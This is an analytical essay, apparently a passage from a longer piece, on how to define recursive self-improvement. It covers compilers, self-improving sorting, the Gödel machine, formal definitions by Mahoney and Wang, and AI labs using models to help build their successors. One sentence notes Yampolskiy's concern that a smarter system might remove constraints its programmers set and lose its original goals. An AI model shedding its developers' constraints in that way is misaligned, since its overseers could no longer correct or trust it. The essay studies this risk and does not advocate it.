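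There is a good reason to expect a fixed point. As Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, points out, an optimising compiler has to produce a program that does the same thing as before, only faster. Let *S* be the source code of a new compiler and *C*₀ an older compiler. Compiling *S* repeatedly gives:

*C*₁ = *C*₀(*S*)

*C*₂ = *C*₁(*S*)

*C*₃ = *C*₂(*S*)

*C*₁ and *C*₂ may run at different speeds, because different compilers produced them. But both are correct translations of *S*, so they turn the same source code into the same output. Therefore *C*₁(*S*) = *C*₂(*S*), so *C*₂ and *C*₃ are identical.

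The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this argument to test it. They build the compiler in three stages like those above and compare the results of the second and third. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's manual for developers, explains that the compiler should produce the same files however it was compiled, so a difference is a sign that something has gone wrong. GCC's installation instructions recommend building it this way mainly because it tests the compiler more thoroughly, and add that the result "could also have better performance".

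If the second self-compilation is supposed to change nothing, it's not obvious where the extra 3 per cent comes from. The optimiser may be working on its own output instead of the original source code. The first pass might delete a calculation that nobody uses, and the second might then delete a variable that only that calculation needed. After a few passes, none of the optimiser's rules would apply.

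The compiler may also have a time limit. If it normally runs out of time before trying every optimisation it knows, a faster version will try more of them. *Recursion, Magic* gives an example of this exception in which compiling itself once makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, so it does 1.2 times as much work in the same time. If speed gains are proportional to the work done, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic, the next version is 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent faster than the original. The one after that is 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent faster, and the total gain never exceeds 25 per cent.

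More generally, if the first application adds a fraction *k* to the compiler's speed, the total gain after *n* applications is *k* + *k*² + … + *kⁿ*. When *k* is less than 1, this approaches *k*/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Gain after one application | After two | After three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 171% | 243.9% | 900% |
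| 1 | 100% | 200% | 300% | None |

This compiler gets better at improving itself, at least in the sense that it finds more optimisations in the same time. Its improvement still levels off if *k* is below 1, because each gain leads to a smaller one.

An ordinary compiler always makes the same choices, so recompiling itself speeds it up only once. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares it to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The bond raises the person's income once. For compound growth, the person would have to keep reinvesting some of the proceeds in more bonds.

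Yampolskiy treats the compiler as an example of a general rule that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region they cannot leave. Even if the rule is true, we can't infer from it how soon they get there or how much they grow first. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, increasing more than 16,000-fold before Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The uranium would have run out eventually, but the reaction could have harmed people nearby long before then.

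### A sorting program with a proven limit

The limit on gains is known exactly for one kind of self-improving program. *Self-Improving Algorithms* (Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues, 2009) presents a sorting program that learns what its inputs usually look like. Yampolskiy cites this paper when he introduces the second level.

Suppose *n* depots each report one number every day, and a program has to sort the numbers. Each depot's number is drawn independently of the others from its own probability distribution, which the program doesn't know. During a training phase, the program collects reports and builds a typical sorted list. It also builds a search tree for each depot, which first checks the places in the list where that depot's number is most likely to fall. If depot 7 nearly always reports a large number, its tree starts near the high end of the list. After training, the program uses the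 trees to place each new number, then sorts the small groups that fall between neighbouring entries.

The possible saving depends on the entropy of the sorted order, which measures how unpredictable the order is. If order *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is:

*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*)

Eight equally likely orders have an entropy of 3, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to tell them apart. Ailon and colleagues proved that, after training, the program's expected running time is O(*n* + *H*), which means it is at most some constant times *n* + *H*.

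They also proved that no sorting method based on comparisons can use fewer than *H* comparisons on average. Each comparison gives a yes or a no, and together the answers have to identify the correct order. Claude Shannon proved that no set of yes-or-no codes can do this with an average length below *H*. Writing out the sorted list takes about *n* more steps. The trained program is therefore already within a constant factor of the best possible, and a successor could only reduce the constant unless it stopped relying on comparisons.

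How much the program gains from training depends on its inputs. If all orders of 1,000 numbers are equally likely, *H* is about 8,530 and training brings no substantial gain. If each depot instead has a fixed pair of numbers, originally picked at random, and reports either one with equal probability each day, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, so *H* is at most 1,000. Each day's list still looks completely random, so a sorter that looks for patterns within a single list finds none. The trained program has learned the pairs, so it sorts the list in time proportional to *n*.

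The program stops changing after training. If too many new depots open, or the old ones start to behave differently, it has to train again. It also depends on the depots being independent. Ailon and colleagues showed that a version able to handle every possible distribution this well would need storage that grows exponentially. People, rather than the program, later improved the way it improves itself. Cheng, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms*, partly relaxed the independence requirement by letting numbers within a hidden group depend on a common cause, as the depots in one region might all depend on the weather.

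### Three causes of levelling off

Gains can end because the task is solved. The van program cannot beat £145, and Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, for which researchers have worked out optimal play. Once a program plays optimally, more intelligence cannot make it play better, though it might play the same moves faster. The sorting program is very nearly optimal.

A program can also stop short of the best solution because its improver is fixed. Suppose both of the van program's surviving loads had become A, B and C, which weigh 95 kg and earn £125. Adding any other parcel would make the van too heavy, removing one would lower the fee, and recombining two identical loads would give the same load. The program would stay at £125, even though £145 is possible. A rule for exchanging one parcel for another would let it replace C with E and then add F, but the program cannot add that rule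 to itself.

Finally, a program may run out of easy improvements while harder ones remain possible. Suppose a program has 100 equally important on-off settings, 50 of which are wrong. On each attempt, it flips one setting at random and keeps the change if it helps. At first, half of its attempts succeed, but when only one setting is wrong, the chance of success is 1 in 100. On average, the first 25 corrections take about 68 attempts and the last 25 take about 382.

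| Cause | Example | What would bring further gains |
|---|---|---|
| The task is solved | Van earning £145 | Nothing, on this measure |
| The improver is fixed | Van stuck at £125 | A new way of making changes |
| The easy gains are used up | Program with a few wrong settings left | More attempts, or better-chosen ones |

The last two causes overlap, because how easy a gain is depends partly on the improver. If the program could tell which of its settings were wrong, the last correction would be as easy as the first. But some problems may get harder faster than any improver gets better. Yudkowsky calls this possibility "intelligence fizzle" and presents it as one of several positions in the debate. If *w* units of work bring a gain of only log *w*, adding that gain to the work raises the gain to log(*w* + log *w*). With logarithms to base 2 and 1,000 units of work, the gain rises from 9.97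 to 9.98 and then hardly moves.

### Is levelling off a mark of the second level?

Diminishing returns are reasonable to expect at the second level, since a fixed improver will usually run out of improvements it can find. But they are a poor way to tell the levels apart, because a system can level off even if its improver has improved.

EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, is a real example. It used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for the war game Traveller, and it became champion without having played a human before. It also had rules for suggesting new rules, and these could modify each other and themselves. For instance, it changed the rule "investigate extreme cases" to investigate cases close to the extremes. According to *Recursion, Magic*, it still stopped making progress, even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thinks its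 search was too slow because it changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures. Since EURISKO could modify the rules it used to improve itself, a fixed improver cannot be the whole reason it stopped.

If we define recursive self-improvement (RSI) to exclude any system that levels off, the theory that RSI escapes diminishing returns becomes true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how software behaves. Yampolskiy doesn't consistently define RSI that way, since he allows that RSI software might reach an upper bound after a finite number of rewrites. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. On that view, a system can have both, and whether it levels off depends on which is stronger.

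A system can also keep getting better without any improvement in its improver. Yudkowsky notes that an unchanged chess program gains playing strength roughly linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. Doubling the computing power every year would therefore improve the program by about the same amount each year. Under Yampolskiy's rule, adding resources this way is not recursive improvement.

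Whether gains are shrinking can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a program halves its error rate in every round, from 16 per cent to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Its gains in accuracy shrink from 8 percentage points to 4, 2 and 1. But the average number of tasks per error rises from 6.25 to 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, so each gain by that measure is twice as large as the previous one.

It is better to classify a system by whether its improver changes than by the shape of its progress curve. The sorting program belongs at the second level because its training procedure never changes. It would belong there even if its inputs were so varied that it kept getting faster for years.

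## What does recursive self-improvement require?

Yampolskiy requires a recursively self-improving system to improve its own ability to improve. He also expects it to replace its own algorithm, avoid diminishing returns and keep improving indefinitely. He treats these as one idea, but they are separate conditions, and a system can meet some without meeting all of them.

### Four conditions in one definition

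The 2015 papers describe recursive self-improvement (RSI) in four ways:

- Each new version is better at making later versions.
- The system can replace its whole algorithm with a completely different approach, and can do so more than once.
- Its gains do not shrink, and even grow over time.
- Its improvement is open-ended.

Yampolskiy treats indefinite improvement as a consequence of gains that never diminish. He adds that such a system might replace most of its source code from one generation to the next.

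Replacing a program's algorithm has little to do with improving its ability to improve itself. Suppose a programmer gives a program ten sorting methods and tells it to switch to the next one every month. It replaces its whole algorithm nine times, but its rule for switching never changes. Another program might adjust only its mutation rate, a single number, and become much better at finding improvements.

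Even the first condition is ambiguous, because Yampolskiy compares each new version with "the original algorithm" rather than with the version just before it. Suppose version 2 is twice as good as version 1 at improving programs, and versions 3 to 100 are only as good as version 2. Every new version beats the original, so the system meets the condition as written, even though its ability to improve programs increased only once. Comparing each version with its predecessor is closer to the idea of getting better at getting better.

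People still mean different things by RSI. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no people. The researchers decided not to use it as a technical term. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes open-ended RSI from "bounded self-refinement".

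### A toy model

Suppose the gain in each round of improvement is the improver's skill multiplied by the opportunity that remains. The first gain is 10, and the remaining opportunity halves every round. If the improver's skill stays the same, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20.

Now suppose the improver also becomes 10 per cent more skilled every round. Each gain is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times the one before, so the gains are 10, 5.5, 3.0 and so on, and their total approaches 10/(1 − 0.55), or about 22.2. By the tenth round the improver is 2.4 times as skilled as at the start, but only 1/512 of the opportunity is left. The system gets better at improving itself every round, but its gains still shrink and their total is limited.

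| Growth in skill per round | First three gains | Total approaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 5, 2.5 | 20 |
| 10% | 10, 5.5, 3.0 | 22.2 |
| 50% | 10, 7.5, 5.6 | 40 |
| 90% | 10, 9.5, 9.0 | 200 |
| 100% | 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| 120% | 10, 11, 12.1 | No limit |

Skill has to double every round just to keep the gains constant, and the gains grow only if skill grows faster than opportunity shrinks. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, omits this condition when it says that if an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step will yield exponentially more improvements than the last.

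Improvement can also be open-ended even if the improver never gets better. Suppose skill stays fixed but opportunity declines more slowly, so that the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. The gains shrink every round, but their total eventually passes any number, including 100 in round 12,367.

The model also shows why it is hard to tell from gains alone whether an improver has improved. Anyone who saw only the gains of 10, 5.5 and 3.0 would probably conclude that the improver was getting worse. A fair comparison gives the old and new improvers the same task and resources, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes.

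As Yampolskiy reports it, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if an AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and that one can do the same, then repeating the process leads to superintelligence. But in the toy model, every version is better than the last and the total may still never reach 23. Chalmers therefore needs a further assumption, the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI. The toy model violates this thesis because each new version faces a harder problem than its predecessor.

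Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more general model, for research systems that may include people. It compares how strongly better AI speeds up research with how quickly further progress gets harder:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is the boost that an increase in AI capability could give to later research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and development, and *σ* is the rate at which progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, their effects fade. In the toy model with skill growing by 10 per cent, this ratio is log 1.1/log 2, or about 0.14.

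The ratio *R* can change as research advances. In Burtsev's main example, progress *x* runs from 0 to a frontier at 1, and *σ* = 2/(1 − *x*). If *χa* stays at 3, *R* starts at 1.5, falls to 1 at *x* = 1/3, and reaches 0.3 at *x* = 0.8. The system stops amplifying its own gains once *R* falls below 1, even though better AI still speeds up research as strongly as before. A major scientific advance could move the frontier and restart the amplification.

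### Does buying hardware count?

Under Yampolskiy's rule, a system that engineers faster memory might show recursive self-improvement, but one that only buys more computing resources does not, because it "doesn't become better at improving itself".

The reason doesn't quite support the rule. Suppose a program tests 1,000 changes to itself every night, and one change in 10,000 helps. It finds an improvement about every ten nights. With a second computer, it finds one about every five nights, so in an ordinary sense it has become better at improving itself. The rule makes more sense if "better" means more improvement for the same amount of computation, because the program still has to test about 10,000 changes to find a good one, however many computers it uses.

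On that reading, though, faster memory shouldn't count either, because it speeds up the tests without making them more productive. Yampolskiy himself then says that hardware improvements generally make a system faster, while improving its ability to make improvements requires new algorithms. Designing new memory may show engineering skill that the system could also apply to itself, but the memory is not that skill.

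Burtsev's model supports the distinction behind the rule. In the model's simplest form, extra computing power or research spending speeds up progress without changing *R*. A system can therefore improve quickly while *R* is below 1, or slowly while *R* is above 1.

The excluded kind of growth could still be large. Yampolskiy cites the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because it could not compete with a company like Intel. A system that earned enough to double its number of computers every year would have over 1,000 times as many after ten years, but if it bought nothing else, it would not show RSI under Yampolskiy's rule.

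### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Yampolskiy counts as a form of exhaustive search, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it works:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's goal. The goal might be to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
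2. The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques. Each can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it. It can add a line to the proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording something the machine has observed about its own state, so it cannot insert an invalid step.
3. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. It must state that switching to the rewrite at a particular time *t*₁ gives more expected reward than carrying on with the current software.
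4. If there is still time before *t*₁, the machine waits for that moment and runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The software has to contain a description of itself. It can do this without circularity, in a similar way to a program that includes instructions for printing its own text.

In the third step's comparison, "carrying on" includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose one rewrite would save the machine an hour, but using it would prevent a later rewrite that would save ten. Then switching is not better than carrying on, and a machine with sound axioms cannot prove that it is. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine would not gain by waiting for a better one. This optimality is only relative to the machine's axioms and its first proof searcher.

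Schmidhuber's searcher looks through programs that write proofs, whereas simpler designs go through every possible proof in order of length. It does this because a short program can write a long proof. Each program *w* has a starting probability *P*(*w*), and in phase *i* the searcher runs it for up to 2*ⁱP*(*w*) steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets up to one step in phase 3 and up to 128 steps in phase 10.

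The search takes roughly 1/*P*(*w*) times as long as running the right technique alone. If techniques are built from ten equally likely instructions, one that is 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search would take about three million years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls this searcher asymptotically optimal because 1/*P*(*w*) does not grow with the difficulty of the task, but this factor can still make the search impractically slow.

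The machine can improve its own improver, the proof searcher. Schmidhuber says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. But the design doesn't require the machine to improve its proof searcher. In *2006* (2007), a paper on the history and future of AI, he notes that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher.

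One of his examples shows how that could happen. The machine's environment gives the most reward for pressing a lever repeatedly, but its problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. The machine can quickly prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. If the proof searcher would slow the pressing, the best rewrite also deletes the searcher. The machine then presses the lever for as long as it runs and never rewrites itself again.

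Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the requirement for proof impractical. Later designs named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead, so they give up its guarantee.

### The case of a single improvement

Yampolskiy calls the lever-pressing machine the "most trivial case" of RSI. It has made one fundamental improvement and can make no more, so its improvement is not open-ended. It also never produces another version, so there is no way to tell whether its improver got better.

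A single improvement fails most of the conditions for RSI, so it should not count as a real instance, even a trivial one. Mathematicians often include trivial cases to keep a definition simple, but a trivial case such as a one-item list still meets every condition for being a list. If a single improvement counted as RSI, a program that once replaced a slow sorting method with a completely different and much faster one would arguably be recursively self-improving.

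After one successful rewrite, an observer cannot tell whether the system will make a hundred more or none. The rewrite shows that the old version could produce a better program, but the observer needs to see a second round to learn whether the new version is better at producing improvements.

### Mahoney's definition

Mahoney's formal definition of improvement, which scores a program's output with a goal function *G*, also leads to a definition of RSI. An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, each of which at some point scores higher than the one before and is never overtaken by it afterwards. Mahoney adds a special input, −1, that tells a program to output another program. *P*₁ is recursively self-improving if, for every *i*,

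*Pᵢ*(−1) = *Pᵢ*₊₁

and the programs form an improving sequence. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, restates the definition in the same form.

Mahoney's definition does not require a program to get better at improving itself. Suppose each program contains a version number *n*. Given an ordinary input *t* and enough time to do the addition, it outputs *t* + *n*. Given −1, it prints a copy of itself with *n* increased by one. If higher outputs are better, each version scores exactly 1 higher than the last, so the programs form an improving sequence. The first program is therefore recursively self-improving by this definition, even though every version improves itself in the same way, by adding one to *n*.

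The gains can also shrink. Suppose an output of *m* scores 20 − 20/2*ᵐ*, so that outputs of 1, 2 and 3 score 10, 15 and 17.5. Each version improves on the last, but none reaches 20. This is the toy model with a fixed improver, and it also satisfies Mahoney's definition.

Mahoney noticed a related problem soon after announcing a draft of the paper on a mailing list in September 2008. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, quotes him admitting that, under these definitions, RSI is no different from a simple program whose output would improve if it had more time. A single fixed program could generate as many versions as time allowed, run the latest and output its answer, so its score would rise with time just as if it were rewriting itself.

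Mahoney then suggested a different test, that RSI should use no outside information that was not available at the start. The program would have to know its goal and be able to check its progress. He would therefore exclude evolution and ordinary machine learning, but thought books on how to write books might qualify.

### How much complexity can a program gain?

Mahoney also proved that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th version grows no faster than log *n*. The algorithmic complexity of something, which we can write as *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. To print *Pₙ*, a program needs only *P*₁, the number *n*, and a short loop that gives the current version the input −1 and repeats this *n* − 1 times. Therefore:

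*K*(*Pₙ*) ≤ *K*(*P*₁) + *K*(*n*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the loop. Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* digits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends, so *K*(*Pₙ*) is O(log *n*). If the first version is a million bits long, the millionth needs only about 20 bits more, apart from those extra digits and the loop.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, includes a stronger claim among the arguments against RSI: a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc showed that this is false by imagining a machine that copies itself and raises a model number each time, much like the program above. All the copies are different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so eventually some copy must be more complex. The machine that made the earliest such copy was itself no more complex than the first, so it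 was simpler than the copy it made.

Yampolskiy takes the log *n* bound to imply that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is right about one kind of knowledge, since a program with no input cannot work out which numbers a delivery depot will report tomorrow, however often it rewrites itself. But McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, replies to de Blanc that any real device has an enormously complex input, which makes the issue moot.

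He also argues that complexity is the wrong measure. A billion personal computers have roughly the same algorithmic complexity as one, since "make a billion of these" is a short instruction, but they can do far more. The measure also leaves out time. A short program can work out the best move in every position of noughts and crosses and print the results as a table. The table is barely more complex than the program, but a player with the table can move at once.

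Yudkowsky also notes in *Complexity and Intelligence* that adding random digits to a program raises its complexity without making it better at mathematics. He accepts that a closed program can never solve certain problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever finish. That limit applies however the program improves itself, but it leaves enormous room for improvement.

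### Wang's definition

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, starts with a finite set of programs, each with a score, where lower is better. The current program generates another from the set according to its own fixed probabilities. If the new program has a lower score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the current program generates another.

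On its own, this doesn't require a better improver either, because the score could measure anything. But Wang defines the score as the expected number of steps a program needs to reach the best program in the set, through whatever successors it generates. A lower score therefore means the program is better at reaching the best one.

In one example there are four programs, and *p*₁ is the best, with a score of 0. Program *p*₂ generates *p*₁ three-quarters of the time, so it takes 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average. Program *p*₃ generates each of the four programs a quarter of the time. Half of its attempts bring no improvement, a quarter reach *p*₁ at once, and a quarter reach *p*₂, which needs another 4/3 steps. Its score *S* is therefore:

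*S* = 1 + ½*S* + ¼ × 4/3

which gives 8/3. Program *p*₄ can reach *p*₁ only by way of *p*₂ and scores about 3.06. A system that goes from *p*₃ to *p*₂ to *p*₁ halves its expected remaining steps and then finishes.

Wang simulated sets of up to about a million programs, in which most programs could generate only 10 to 100 others. The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the system always found the best program.

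But computing the scores in advance took longer than checking every program to find the best one, as Wang acknowledges. The scores can't be computed without knowing which program is best. The simulation therefore shows how quickly a system could improve if it could already judge its successors perfectly. According to Wang, how a program could gain that ability is an open problem.

Mahoney's definition requires improvement to continue forever, but does not require the program to become better at making improvements. Wang's definition, with this score, does require that, but the improvement stops once it reaches the best program. The table compares both definitions and two earlier examples with Yampolskiy's four conditions.

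| System | Improver gets better | Algorithm replaced repeatedly | Gains do not shrink | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, skill growing 10% a round | Yes | Not specified | No | No, the total stays below 22.3 |
| Gödel machine that becomes a lever-presser | No | No | Only one gain | No |
| Program that adds one to its version number | No | No | Yes, if higher outputs are better | Yes, if higher outputs are better |
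| Wang's system going from *p*₃ to *p*₂ to *p*₁ | Yes, until it reaches *p*₁ | Yes, if the programs use different methods | Yes, each change saves 4/3 steps | No |

### A proof that RSI is impossible

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that deliberate RSI cannot happen. Let *R*₁ be a program that cannot solve some problem *X*. If *R*₁ could modify itself and then solve *X*, the modification could count as part of the solution process, so *R*₁ could already solve *X*, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore *R*₁ cannot make any modification that would let it solve *X*. Informally, a program that can produce a more intelligent program must already be as capable as the program it produces.

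The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. The phrase might mean that *R*₁ can solve *X* as it is now, within some time limit, or that *R*₁ would solve *X* eventually, after any amount of rewriting. Suppose *R*₁ would need 1,000 hours to solve a certain kind of puzzle directly, but could spend 24 hours rewriting itself as *R*₂, which solves one in an hour. If the limit is one hour, *R*₁ cannot solve a puzzle and *R*₂ can, and there is no contradiction. If the limit is 25 hours, *R*₁ can solve one by first turning into *R*₂, so the claim that *R*₁ cannot solve it is false.

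Let *C*(*P*, *T*) be the set of problems that program *P* can solve within time *T*, including any time it spends rewriting itself. The argument establishes only that

*C*(*R*₂, ∞) ⊆ *C*(*R*₁, ∞)

With unlimited time, *R*₁ can solve everything *R*₂ can, because it can become *R*₂. This doesn't determine how *C*(*R*₁, *T*) compares with *C*(*R*₂, *T*) when *T* is an hour or a year. Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster as an improvement, so by his definition *R*₂ improves on *R*₁.

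One could defend the proof by defining a program's ability to include everything the program could ever become. Its ability would then never increase, but only because it already includes every future improvement. Yudkowsky compares a similar argument to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Even under this definition, someone who needs an answer today would prefer *R*₂.

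If the proof worked, it would also rule out weak self-improvement, because it doesn't mention the improver. But the sorting program of Ailon and colleagues provably becomes faster after training on suitable inputs. After training, it can sort some lists within a step limit that it couldn't meet before.

Mahoney's informal version is harder to dismiss because it covers testing as well as producing. On this view, any agent that can dependably build or even recognise a smarter one must have that level of intelligence itself. A program that cannot recognise a better successor might well keep a worse one. But recognising a better answer is often easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard. A program can therefore give its successor a problem that the program cannot solve itself,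 and easily check the answer.

In a later message, Mahoney considers tests of this kind, including a chess match between a program and a modified copy, after which only the winner survives. The match can show that the copy is stronger even if the parent cannot play as well. But a randomly altered copy might cheat, and improvement would stop once the programs had solved chess completely. Increasingly hard factoring problems would avoid that limit, though Mahoney objects that nobody has proved such problems to be hard. Still, a successor that factors numbers its parent cannot is better at factoring. It may be no better at designing programs, so the parent would have to test the programs its successor builds to check for improvement in that ability.

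## Where does the "self" begin and end?

A recursively self-improving program might replace most of its source code in every generation, which makes it hard to say what has improved itself. Yampolskiy raised this puzzle in February 2015 and suggested avoiding it by changing what RSI stands for. The question has since become practical, because AI models now help build their successors in laboratories that also contain people, computers and other software. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends partly on which of these we count as the system.

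### When most of the code is replaced

Suppose a program has 1,000 lines, and each version rewrites 60 per cent of them, old and new alike. On average, 400 of the original lines are left after one rewrite, 160 after two and about 10 after five. After ten, there are probably none. If a program is its source code, a better program has replaced the original, so the original did not improve itself.

Two versions could also be judged the same program by descent or by role, but both criteria can count clearly different programs as the same one. If each version continues the one that wrote it, a card game written by the program would be a later version of that program. Under the role criterion, a delivery company might call whatever currently plans its routes "the routing program", much as a town still has the same fire brigade after all the original firefighters have retired. The routing program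 would then survive even if the company deleted it and bought a rival's.

Yampolskiy suggests that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Only the goals have to carry over from one version to the next, so it no longer matters whether the new system is the same "self". He qualifies the suggestion with "perhaps" and then goes back to describing the three levels in terms of self-improvement.

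This reading has two problems. The first program can keep running unchanged next to its successor, so a program that never alters itself could reach the third level without having reached the first, and the levels would no longer be nested. The words "source code" also exclude too much. If a laboratory runs the same training program on better data and gets a far more capable model, the weights are different but no source code has improved.

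The condition about goals is the most awkward, because Yampolskiy expects a smarter system to remove constraints that its programmers gave it. If RSI preserves goals by definition, the term excludes one of the dangers he discusses, a system that becomes far more capable and loses its original goals.

### Direct and indirect improvement

Whether RSI is direct (the system makes every modification itself) or indirect (it has help) also depends on where the system ends. For example, program A might be able to rewrite only program B, and B only A, with each getting better at rewriting the other. This is indirect RSI if the system is A alone, because A needs B to rewrite it, but direct RSI if the system is the pair, because nothing outside the pair changes either program.

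Including people in a system also makes it unclear where the "self" ends. Yampolskiy describes a "hybrid RSI system" that includes both an AI program and a human scientist. He calls it indirect, presumably because he counts only the software as "the system itself". If the scientist counted too, the hybrid would be direct, since it makes all its own modifications. He expected hybrids to do well because mixed teams had already succeeded at chess and theorem proving, and he thought they might enhance biological intelligence as well as AI. In a complete hybrid, the scientist and the program would improve each other.

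Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term RSI in roughly the direct sense. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply it to an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". An AI that designed its successors without help but never produced one better at designing the next would meet this definition, though not the 2015 one.

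### One case, three boundaries

Suppose a laboratory runs a language model, Model 1, inside a scaffold that lets it do experiments. People ask it to find changes to the laboratory's training program that will make the next model better. It tries 100 changes a week and finds 5 that help. It also keeps notes on what failed, and using them raises the number it finds to 6 a week, but the way it takes notes never changes.

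People check the results and use the improved program to train Model 2 from scratch. The laboratory then gives Model 2 the same scaffold, computers and starting program that Model 1 had, with no notes, and it finds 8 useful changes a week. Model 2 helps train Model 3, which finds 12 a week under the same conditions. Model 1's weights stay the same throughout.

If the system is Model 1 alone, it has helped to make a better model but has not changed, so it doesn't reach even the first level.

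If the system is Model 1 with its scaffold, it has changed its own notes and got better at its task. This is weak self-improvement, because its way of taking notes never improves. Finding changes to the training program is this agent's task, not its way of improving itself.

If the system is the whole laboratory, the models are parts of it. The laboratory uses each model to help produce the next, and each model is better at that work than the last. The system is therefore getting better at improving itself, and this is recursive self-improvement for as long as the pattern continues.

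| Boundary | What changes | Who makes the change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Model 1 with its scaffold | Its notes | The agent | Weak self-improvement |
| The whole laboratory | Its training program and its models | People and models together | Recursive self-improvement |

Two people could agree about every experiment in this example and still place it at different levels. They could also disagree about whether the laboratory's RSI is direct, because it is indirect if only the software counts as the system but direct if the people are part of the system too.

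Under the second boundary, one could instead treat the scaffold as the lasting part and the model as a replaceable component. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 then improves the agent, with people's help, and the agent shows indirect RSI. Anthropic has repeatedly changed the model inside Claude Code, its programming agent, while keeping the agent's name. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. That is a great deal of self-modification, but it does not show that Claude Code became better at writing code.

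The boundary can also be wider than one laboratory. Burtsev extends his model to several research groups that learn from each other, which can amplify improvements together even if none does so alone. Suppose a gain of one unit at either of two laboratories leads, in the next development cycle, to a further 0.7 units at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Without the exchange, the gains over the next three cycles would shrink from 0.7 units to 0.49 and 0.34. With it, the two laboratories' combined gains grow from 1.1 units to 1.21 and 1.33.

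### Do the scientists have to improve?

Yampolskiy did not count the AI research of 2015 as self-improvement, because the scientists "remain unenhanced". This is reasonable if the scientists are the ones making the improvements. At the time they largely were, since people had the ideas, wrote most of the code and judged the results.

But his reason does not rule out every system that contains unenhanced people. He leaves open the possibility that an RSI program could have an unchanging module for verifying changes. If it can, an RSI laboratory can have unchanging scientists who do the same job. The classification should depend on whether the parts that do the improving get better.

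Unenhanced people can still limit how far the process goes. Suppose developing a model used to take 80 weeks of programming and experiments, followed by 20 weeks of people choosing directions and checking results. If AI does the programming and experiments ten times faster, the total falls from 100 weeks to 28, so development is 3.6 times as fast. If the next model does that part ten times faster again, the total falls to 20.8 weeks, or 4.8 times as fast as originally. The total can't fall below 20 weeks unless AI also takes over some of the choosing and checking.

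Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes too, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

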